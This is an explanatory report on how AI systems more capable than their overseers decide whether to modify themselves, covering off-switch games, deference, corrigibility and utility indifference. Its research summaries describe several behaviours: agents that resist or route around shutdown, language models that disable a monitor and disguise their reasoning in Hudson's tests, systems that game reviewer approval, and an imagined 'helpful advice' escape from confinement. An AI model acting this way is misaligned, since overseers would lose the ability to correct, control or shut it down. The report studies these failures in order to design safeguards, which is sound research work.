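# Self-modification decisions by AI systems more capable than their overseers

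## The decision to self-modify and the part an overseer plays

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own code, parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), decision procedure or goals, or when it replaces itself with a new system. The system and its overseer share the job of judging beforehand whether such a change is good. The overseer is the person or group entitled to approve, reject or reverse the change. The decision becomes hard when the system is far more capable than its overseer, because the overseer cannot predict what the changed system will do or fully check the reasons for the change.

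Researchers use "self-modification" and related terms differently. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, kept "self-modification" for programs that rewrite their code without improving, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. He reserved "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also get better at improving themselves. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found "self-improvement" used both for models that revise their own answers and for models that train on data they have generated. Revising an answer doesn't change the system, so only the training is self-modification as this report uses the term. This wide sense has the advantage of not assuming that the change is an improvement, which is the point in dispute.

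### Why a changed system counts as a successor

Theorists usually regard the system that exists after a self-modification as a successor, an agent that the earlier system chose to build. This sounds odd for a small patch, but less odd after many rounds of modification, when most of the original code may be gone. Yampolskiy asks what "self" could refer to by then, and suggests thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better.

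Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach the same view by a different argument. An agent that is part of the world it acts on has no special access to its future self, which its present actions shape as they do other parts of the world. Keeping its own goals stable is therefore much the same task as building a helper that shares them. They compare this to royal succession and note that it is unclear who is in charge. The earlier agent has all the power because it decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent.

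### Origins

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. The statistician I. J. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under that condition, human overseers would take instruction from the machine on how to control it.

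In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge quoted the passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to create still greater minds, on ever shorter time scales, and thought that human models of the future would stop working at that point.

Neither man offered a model of the decision itself. Work on one developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft in 2013. The post that announced it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats. An agent design "tiles" if its earlier stages have no incentive to change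 its later ones. Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability, created a problem for the simplest version. The field has stayed very small. In his project description *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski wrote that he was the only person he knew of who had worked on tiling and still did.

### Scoring a change

Most formal accounts of the decision start from expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

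Suppose a program routes parcels, and its utility function is the number that arrive on time in a day. With its current route planner, that number is 600. It has written a new planner that would deliver 800 on time if it works and none if it has a serious fault. If the program assigns a 90% probability to the new planner working, switching has an expected utility of 0.9 × 800 = 720, so it should switch. At 70%, the expected utility is 560, so it should keep the current planner. The break-even probability is 75%, because 0.75 × 800 = 600.

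If an overseer will spot a faulty planner by midday and restore the old one, a bad day still yields 300 parcels. With a 70% chance of success, switching is now worth 560 + 0.3 × 300 = 650 parcels, so a change that was too risky without the overseer is worth making. The break-even point drops to 60%. An overseer who can undo mistakes therefore helps the program achieve its own goal. This is one reason for deference, which means leaving a decision to the overseer although the agent could act on its own judgement. The off-switch game, a small model of an agent and a person able to switch it off, provides a related reason. But all of the gain depends on the overseer noticing the fault by midday. The calculation also rests on the assumption that people wanted the program to deliver parcels on time, which no calculation of this kind can check.

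The 90% reflects logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not had time to compute. The program has the full text of the new planner, and that text determines whether there is a fault, much as the definition of pi determines its millionth digit, but the program hasn't had time to work out the answer. (Demski thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.) Textbook decision theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes an agent that sees every consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent could be sure its future self will act rationally only in the sense of knowing in advance everything that self will do.

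An agent can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. If you could say exactly where a stronger chess player would move, you could make those moves yourself and play just as well. According to *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, an agent that builds a more capable successor must therefore approve it without knowing its exact future actions. The agent can still be confident about the result, as Deep Blue's programmers were before it played Garry Kasparov, even though they didn't know what moves it would make. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky observes the same thing on a smaller scale: a chess player who decides to think for another minute trusts those further thoughts to aim at winning, without knowing what they will be.

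A commenter on the Arbital page objected that a patient person could predict a chess program's every move by working through its calculations on paper, so the program is merely faster than we are. The objection is correct if time is unlimited, but the commenter granted that the principle still holds under time constraints, which decisions about self-modification have. Someone who must decide this week whether a successor may run can't use a prediction that takes a thousand years of arithmetic.

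Vinge's principle is a problem for the parcel calculation, which needed a probability for each outcome but did not say how an agent might get one when the outcome depends on a mind more capable than its own. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which gives the abstract of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, concludes that expected utility maximisation as commonly used fails to reflect the principle, and that an agent must reason about its successors in abstract terms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts approving another agent's judgement about one particular action with giving it general permission to act. Reasoning about successors abstractly commits an agent to a great deal, because whoever gives general permission vouches in advance for every such judgement the other agent might make.

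In working systems, the decision is made at a gate, the step that accepts or rejects a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in many current systems. An agent proposes a code patch, a rewritten prompt or new parameters, and an automated check, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects the proposal. A person can also act as the gate. Either way, the gate has to decide in finite time, while the quality of the change depends on behaviour that may go on indefinitely.

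### The overseer's ability relative to the system

Some formal models have no overseer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), for example, considers an agent that changes its own utility function, and sets aside the possibility that the agent's creator changes it back. When an overseer is present, much depends on how the overseer's abilities compare with the system's.

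Some overseers are more capable than the system they oversee, such as a team of engineers in charge of a program that tunes its own settings. The engineers can usually predict in outline what the changed program will do, and they can check any reason it is able to offer. If they miss a fault, they will probably notice its effects, and they hold the backup copy. Even so, Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that a smarter overseer can still find it hard to reward a weaker agent correctly, because the overseer's estimate of each action has to be free of errors that the agent could foresee and exploit. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an overseer also needs the authority and willingness to intervene, a correct picture of the situation, and an available intervention with acceptable downsides. The engineers' advantage lasts only while the successor, too, remains less capable than they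 are.

If the overseer and the system are about equally capable, a real improvement produces a successor better than both, and neither can predict its actions. The overseer can follow the system's reasons, but checking them fully may take as much work as the system spent on them, so in practice the overseer will check a sample. A second judge of equal ability is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and a copy of the system might well share the blind spot behind a bad proposal. The overseer becomes weaker than the successor as soon as the change takes effect, so it needs to catch a mistake before the successor's advantage makes the change harder to reverse.

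An overseer far less capable than the system cannot predict what the system or its successor will do. It can check the reasons that the system manages to break into simple steps, but must take the rest on trust. It will notice a mistake only if the harm takes a form it recognises, and can reverse the mistake only if it still controls the means of doing so. The system is better placed to check the reasons, but Vinge's principle applies to it as well, so it cannot predict the successor's exact actions either. There may be mistakes that only the successor could detect. The successor's ability to detect them helps if the mistake is a slow algorithm, but if the mistake is in its goals, it will judge those goals by their own standard and find nothing to correct.

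How fast does supervision fail as the gap widens? The evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker but trusted people or systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal strength, rated on the Elo scale that chess uses. At a gap of 400 points the weaker chess player can expect about one point in every eleven games. The model's estimates of how often oversight succeeds at that gap, with the best number of intermediate overseers, differ a lot by task:

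| Oversight game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (hidden flaws in programs) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. None of these games is a decision about self-modification, so I would not carry the percentages over.

Backdoor Code comes closest to self-modification, since a bad proposal is in effect a flaw in a program, and its results are among the worst. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern from earlier work with language models, in which weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not once the gap in capability grows too large.

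*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to another weakness in existing methods. They mostly come with empirical rather than formal guarantees, and they concentrate on single exchanges, whereas a system that keeps modifying itself makes a long series of choices. The paper proposes a method in which overseers need not agree on what the agent should do, as long as together they flag actions that depart a long way from the most conservative option. A weak overseer might manage that, but a self-modification worth making is often a large departure and so could be flagged too.

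### Two gaps in trust

An overseer must decide whether to trust a system more capable than itself, and that system must decide whether to trust a successor more capable still. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers a definition that covers both: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other within some stated range of modifications. The paper also applies the definition to an AI system's trust in people, usually called corrigibility. The system trusts people in this sense if it is content to let them make their own choices, including the choice to change it or shut it down.

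A system with the right goal may still misjudge the successors it builds, and a system that judges successors very well will pass on its own goal even if that goal is slightly wrong. The gap between system and successor also reopens at every change. If each accepted change had a 98% chance of leaving the goal intact, independently of the others, the goal would have about a 36% chance of surviving fifty changes. This gradual departure from the intended goal over a series of accepted changes is called drift. It is hard for the overseer to see because the systems grow more capable with these changes and the overseer may not.

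The more capable party has difficulties too. Demski and Garrabrant compare its position to that of an adult trying to help a toddler optimise the toddler's goals. The goals may be too muddled to count as goals, or may concern things that don't exist. The adult can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing how to set up the questions.

The overseer's approval is weaker evidence because the system that wants the change is often the one explaining it. Demski and colleagues note that a system might get rid of a safeguard either by modifying itself directly or by influencing the humans. Vinge had earlier made a similar point about confinement. He wrote that if you were locked in your house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

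Oversight can fail even when the system isn't deceitful. Moser and colleagues describe how a system that can anticipate how its proposals will be judged may end up optimising for approval instead of the intended aim. Simple selection has a similar effect. If a system drafts a thousand changes and submits the one its reviewers are most likely to approve, that change is selected partly for its merit and partly because of the reviewers' errors. The harder the system searches, the more those errors can affect which change it submits.

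## When a more capable agent has reason to defer

The overseer helped the parcel program after its mistake by restoring the old route planner at midday. A program can also ask its overseer before it changes anything. The better the program's judgement is compared with the overseer's, the less reason it has to ask. One group of researchers has tried to preserve that reason by making agents uncertain about what people want. Another group thinks designers should build agents to accept correction regardless of what the agents calculate.

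### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, although it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

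- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

Suppose the human always makes the right choice. If the robot waits, it gets the action's value, U, when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. If it acts at once, it gets U in either case, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could have either sign. More generally, information that has no downside to obtain, like the human's decision here, can't lower the expected value of a well-made decision. When the robot would otherwise have acted, its gain from waiting is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is.

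The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on U and the robot is uncertain about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would fall between the action's average value and zero, so it couldn't exceed the larger of the two. A robot that is sure of U has nothing to learn from the human, and it will wait only if it expects the human to make no mistakes.

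For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting exactly:

advantage = σ² × (responsiveness of the human to U) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, σ² is the variance around that estimate, and a correction is any case in which the human overrides what the robot would have done. Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow the action as U rises. The advantage of waiting grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks with human error. Their example of a case where waiting is the worse choice is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the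 bell-curve assumption and finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### Asking about a self-modification

Suppose an agent has written a change to itself that is worth +1 to the people it serves if the change is good and −1 if it is bad. The agent thinks the change is good with probability p. Its overseer judges changes of either kind wrongly with probability e. If the agent makes the change without asking, the expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If it defers, a good change gets through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected value is

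p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

When p is above one half, the agent would otherwise go ahead, so deferring is better only if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, or equivalently, if e is less than 1 − p.

| Agent's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − e | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − e | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 − e | 0.05 |
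| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 0.01 |

The agent's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so the rule is to leave the decision to whoever errs less often. At p = 0.6, an overseer who gets three changes in ten wrong is still worth asking. If p rises to 0.95, even an overseer who gets only one in ten wrong is not worth asking, although that would be an impressive record for someone judging a far more capable system. As the agent becomes more capable, the condition for deferring becomes harder to meet, because the agent's own error rate falls while its proposals become harder for the overseer to judge.

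The condition for deferring is easier to meet when a bad change would do more harm. If a bad change is worth −10 instead of −1, acting at p = 0.95 is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and deferring is worth 0.95 − 1.45e, so the agent should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. An agent that gives large harms their proper weight will keep asking about dangerous changes long after it has stopped asking about trivial ones, provided it can recognise which changes are dangerous.

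The single number e also does not distinguish between approving bad changes and rejecting good ones. At equal stakes and p = 0.95, an overseer who catches only half of the bad changes is worth asking only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one good change in 38. An agent loses nothing by consulting an overseer who approves everything, but that overseer prevents no bad changes, so an agent's habit of always asking is poor evidence that its overseer is protecting anyone.

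Asking may also carry a penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies separate penalties to the agent's question and the human's intervention, so asking helps only when the corrections outweigh both. In the example here, a delay with penalty c tightens the condition to e + c < 1 − p. At p = 0.95, a delay penalty of 0.05 cancels the whole value of a perfect overseer.

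Each side in that game also has private information, which suggests the best reply to the worry about a shrinking reason to defer. An overseer who can't follow the code may still know what people want from it. If the question is whether a change serves the overseer's wishes, the overseer's error rate could stay low however capable the agent becomes. This reply works as long as the agent can't learn those wishes another way and the overseer can tell what the change would do.

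Giving a human overseer more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less inclined to defer, because the human can infer something from the agent's decision to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reports this surprising result for a game in which neither player sees everything, and Nayebi (2025) cites it in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

### Obeying orders or serving preferences

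In the off-switch game, the human only approves or stops an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives orders, which the robot may follow or ignore. The robot uses each order as evidence of what the human prefers, then chooses the action that best fits its estimate of those preferences. The researchers measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys.

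*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never gives a mistaken one. If the human is fallible, a robot with a correct model of human preferences does better by sometimes disobeying. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available action. The more mistakes the human makes, the greater the robot's eventual advantage over one that always obeys, though it learns more slowly from the noisier orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

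These results depend on the robot's model being right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the human cared about from the robot's model, so that it might include speed, for example, but not comfort. This robot disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still ended up with the full advantage. They therefore recommended giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

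They also gave the robot a way to detect features missing from its model. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, the robot obeys every order and checks whether the ordered action would be best under a model fitted to that order alone. If it often isn't, the robot's model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this recovered much of the lost value without making robots with complete models perform worse.

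### Confident and mistaken

An agent uses its own estimate of p, and nothing in the calculation checks that estimate. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.95 for its proposed changes, but only 40% of them are good, and its overseer errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates a value of 0.90 for acting and 0.85 for deferring, so it acts. The true values are −0.2 for acting and 0.3 for deferring. The agent has followed the rule correctly but made things worse, by bypassing the overseer who was there to catch such errors.

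Experience with the overseer may not correct the agent's error. With these numbers, the overseer rejects 58% of the proposals, while an agent that trusted both its own estimate and the overseer's record would expect 14%. If the agent keeps its 95% estimate, the simplest explanation for the extra rejections is that the overseer is incompetent. The agent would then put the overseer's error rate at about 59%, worse than chance, and would have even less reason to ask next time. A well-designed agent would also lower its opinion of its own proposals, but how far depends on its prior beliefs about itself and the overseer, which may contain the original error.

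In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) put such an error into the reward function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent scores the −50 outcome as +54. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human orders.

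An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent still expects 54 points from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But when Carey gave the agent a route around the place where the switch worked, the faulty agent took it, because hard-coding the response to a command doesn't remove the agent's reasons for avoiding the command.

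Carey gives a counterexample to Milli and colleagues' suggestion that the agent could detect its own error. In it, the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The agent watches the human repeatedly order what it takes to be a single action and finds that it predicted every order perfectly. It then starts to act on its own, always choosing the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

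Designers could also make the agent doubt itself more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. An agent that can rewrite itself has a great many actions available, so its loss could be large. The extra doubt also has to be about the right thing. Carey's faulty agent was properly uncertain about which outcome it faced but did not account for the possibility that its scoring of the outcomes was wrong.

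Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold for a system whose prior beliefs and reward function contain no errors, but he argues that a shutdown button exists for cases in which other safeguards have failed. He recommends a shutdown module that is small enough to verify rigorously and can override the rest of the system. The system should have some incentive to keep this module even if its programmers made large mistakes elsewhere. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system in the same framework, but he does not do so.

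### Fully updated deference

An agent with accurate beliefs may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

In the self-modification example, if p = 0.6 and the overseer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5, compared with 0.2 for acting at once. But if the agent can first study the overseer's past decisions and other records until it can tell good changes from bad with a 5% error rate, the same formula gives 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. Studying and then acting is therefore worth more than deferring, and the overseer no longer has a part in the decision.

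*Problem of fully updated deference* raises a general objection to basing an agent's acceptance of correction on uncertainty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. For an agent to defer, it must believe that human behaviour reveals which of several possible goals is the true one. But in that case, the agent can watch people, work out the goal and pursue it without them. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, because shutdown would prevent it from pursuing the goal better later.

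This is harmless if the updated goal is the right one, but dangerous if every goal the agent considers possible is wrong. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but that gives it no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

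Designers might try to make the agent's uncertainty about its goal permanent, so that no observation of people could settle it. But then the agent could learn nothing about its goal from people's actions, so it would have no reason to defer to them. It would pursue the average of the possible goals as if that average were a fixed goal. The designers also cannot easily correct the rule by which the agent learns its goal, because by default the agent would resist a change to that rule for the same reasons it would resist a change to the goal.

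*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an observer can learn by watching someone act. If the same action is ideal under two goals, seeing it can't settle which goal the person has, however rational the person is. Suppose the action is the only ideal one under the first goal and one of three equally good ones under the second. An observer who began at even odds would put the first goal at 75% after seeing it. Such limits could delay full updating, but they don't restore deference, because the agent may simply average over the goals it can't tell apart.

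Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that the objection leaves designers with the task of choosing the right starting beliefs, which may be feasible. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that if designers could specify beliefs that reliably led to the right goal, an AI could improve itself as fast as it liked, but argues that nobody knows how to do this. As a possible solution, it considers an agent that expects its reasoning to reach the wrong conclusion even after accounting for that expectation, and that treats an attempted shutdown as evidence that this has happened. Nobody has specified such an agent. The objection also applies only to agents capable enough to foresee how they will update their beliefs, so uncertainty can still be useful in weaker systems.

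### Building in acceptance of correction

Designers can apply the condition on e using their own estimate of p. Suppose they think that a change the agent calls 95% safe is good only 80% of the time, because the agent's goal or its model may be wrong. They then want the agent to defer to any overseer who errs less than 20% of the time, but by its own estimate the agent has reason to defer only to one who errs less than 5% of the time. If the overseer's error rate is between 5% and 20%, the agent needs some basis for deferring other than its own estimate.

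Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, sought to design an agent with no incentive to resist correction. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. By default an agent has reason to protect its goals, since it will achieve them less well if they are changed. They doubted that uncertainty would remove this incentive. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist if its programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. They also rejected penalties for deception, because these give an agent a reason to search for forms of manipulation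 that the penalties don't cover.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and sets five requirements. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. It should build successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

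"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) examines utility indifference as its main candidate for making an agent accept shutdown. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent scores outcomes by its normal utility function. If somebody does, it scores them by a shutdown utility function plus a correction that makes the expected score the same in both cases. The agent then gains nothing by sacrificing its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

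The correction can give an agent a reason to press its own button. For example, if an agent gains 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it will build a device that presses the button on tails. Compensation for a press equals what the agent would expect without one, and with the device in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore expects 10 however the coin lands, instead of an average of 5. Carey found another weakness in a simple version of indifference. The agent would avoid the button for even a slight gain, such as from reusing its parts.

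*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead proposes giving the agent the final goal of being shut down. An agent capable enough to seize control of its shutdown button would press it, so escape would end in shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with this goal might threaten or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

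### Whether a successor inherits it

An agent that accepts correction is of little use if it replaces itself with one that doesn't. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that the agent wants to keep even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues proved that their version of utility indifference fails this test, because the agent won't give up anything, however small, to make its successors obey shutdown commands.

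Suppose an agent can build a successor with a working shutdown button, worth 100 by its normal goal, or one without, worth 101 because it saves a little effort. If somebody orders a shutdown, the first scores 0 by the shutdown utility function and the second scores −1,000. The correction that stops the agent from resisting the button raises each score to the successor's normal value, adding 100 to the first and 1,101 to the second. The agent therefore expects 100 from the safe successor and 101 from the unsafe one, whether or not anybody presses the button. It builds the unsafe one because the correction also cancels the penalty for leaving the button out.

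Soares and colleagues saw a tension between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues only its normal goal until a shutdown command arrives will devote no resources to keeping its successors obedient. One told to preserve obedience whatever that takes might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it can be shut down. They left open how much an agent should devote to this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates their broad problem from narrower versions that concern only how an agent responds to shutdown requests. The version it studies excludes the preservation of safety measures, so solving it wouldn't settle whether successors inherit obedience.

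*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent has reason to accept updates. The agent can refuse updates without penalty. Each action earns the value it would have had if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them. Suppose walking straight to a target and refusing shutdown is worth 10, taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1. Walking straight there and accepting shutdown then earns 10.1, the highest score available. The agent also receives its reward when it selects an action, before the action takes effect, so it can't increase that reward by rewriting its own goal.

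To cover successors, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf, again without penalty, and penalises creating an incorrigible successor by more than the agent could possibly gain from it. He proves that corrigibility then passes from each agent to its successors, with no loss of performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The list is hard to write for a system far more capable than its overseer, because someone has to recognise an incorrigible successor before it exists, and the successor may not come from anything that looks like training.

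Hudson tested the basic transformation on three language models by writing the transformed goal into their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of trials with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 90% of trials. The method is meant to make models accept correction, and somebody still has to correct the faulty goal. None of the models had the chance to build a successor.

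The transformation also doesn't solve the problem Carey raised, in which an agent dismantles the button to reuse its parts. Hudson notes that disrupting the update channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect of something else. If dismantling the channel brings a slight gain under the original goal, the transformed agent still gets that gain.

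Nayebi starts from the result that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment where an agent can shut itself down, rewire its own reward or reach disasters that the reward function scores as good. Nayebi therefore ranks five separate scores: deference to the human, preservation of the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world and, last, success at the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. This agent waits for approval whatever its confidence p and the overseer's error rate e. If the agent's confidence is justified, waiting at p = 0.95 with an overseer who errs 30% of the time yields 0.65 instead of 0.9. In return, waiting provides protection in case that confidence isn't justified.

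A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds of play and to agents that create others, allowing for small errors in what the agent has learned, but its conditions are severe. The safety margins must be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible reward in a round and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round compared with this one. With the scores weighted in Nayebi's order, the smallest margin is less than a quarter of B, so γ must be below one ninth. An agent planning its own replacement has to give the future far more weight than that. A γ below one ninth also makes the bound on the probability of failure grow more than ninefold with each extra round.

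In Nayebi's model, successor agents are corrigible because the model defines creating a successor as copying the five scores exactly. This definition describes what designers should aim for, but it does not show whether an agent that could build a successor in other ways would still copy the scores. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period remain possible.

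Training might produce deference without any of these constructions. *The Oversight Game* recovers the off-switch game as a special case in which the agent permits oversight because of the rewards it has learned from, with no built-in uncertainty about human wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training may plausibly make corrigibility a stable attractor, a disposition to which a system returns after small departures. This would answer the objection that a capable agent's calculations must lead it to stop deferring, because its deference wouldn't depend on those calculations. However, a successor would be trained with the designers' rewards only if its builder chose to use them.

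## Agents that can rewrite their policy or their goals

Whether an agent gives its successor the same goal depends on how the agent values the future. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to protect its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions also pursue it. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for one kind of agent but fails for two others. Designers are likely to build those two kinds if they forget that the agent can change itself.

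### Choosing the next policy

In the model, the agent acts at each time step and then receives a percept, which is its observation of the world. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. One part of each action affects the world, and the other names the policy the agent will use at the next step. To keep its current policy, the agent names that policy. In another version, the action sets the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy under that function.

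Rewriting a policy and rewriting a goal differ less than they seem to. For any policy, there is a utility function that reaches its maximum only when the latest action is the one the policy would pick. An agent that can choose any goal can therefore choose any behaviour.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so a program that plays differently after a thousand games may still be following the policy it started with.

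Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any change to itself at any step, which exaggerates what a real system could do. If an agent with that much freedom chooses not to modify itself, an agent with fewer options should choose the same. The utility function scores only what happens in the world, not modifications themselves. A penalty for all modifications would also deter useful ones, such as rewriting code to produce almost the same behaviour in less time.

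Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, so an agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they score a possible future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
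- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts that each policy it installs will choose the actions from then on.

In the formulas, hₖ is the history up to step k and uₖ is the utility function in force at step k. E₀ is an average over futures in which the present policy keeps choosing, and E₁ is an average over futures in which the installed policies choose. The sums run from k = t onward.

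| Agent | Value of an action at step t |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E₀[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ] |
| Ignorant | E₀[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] |
| Realistic | E₁[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] |

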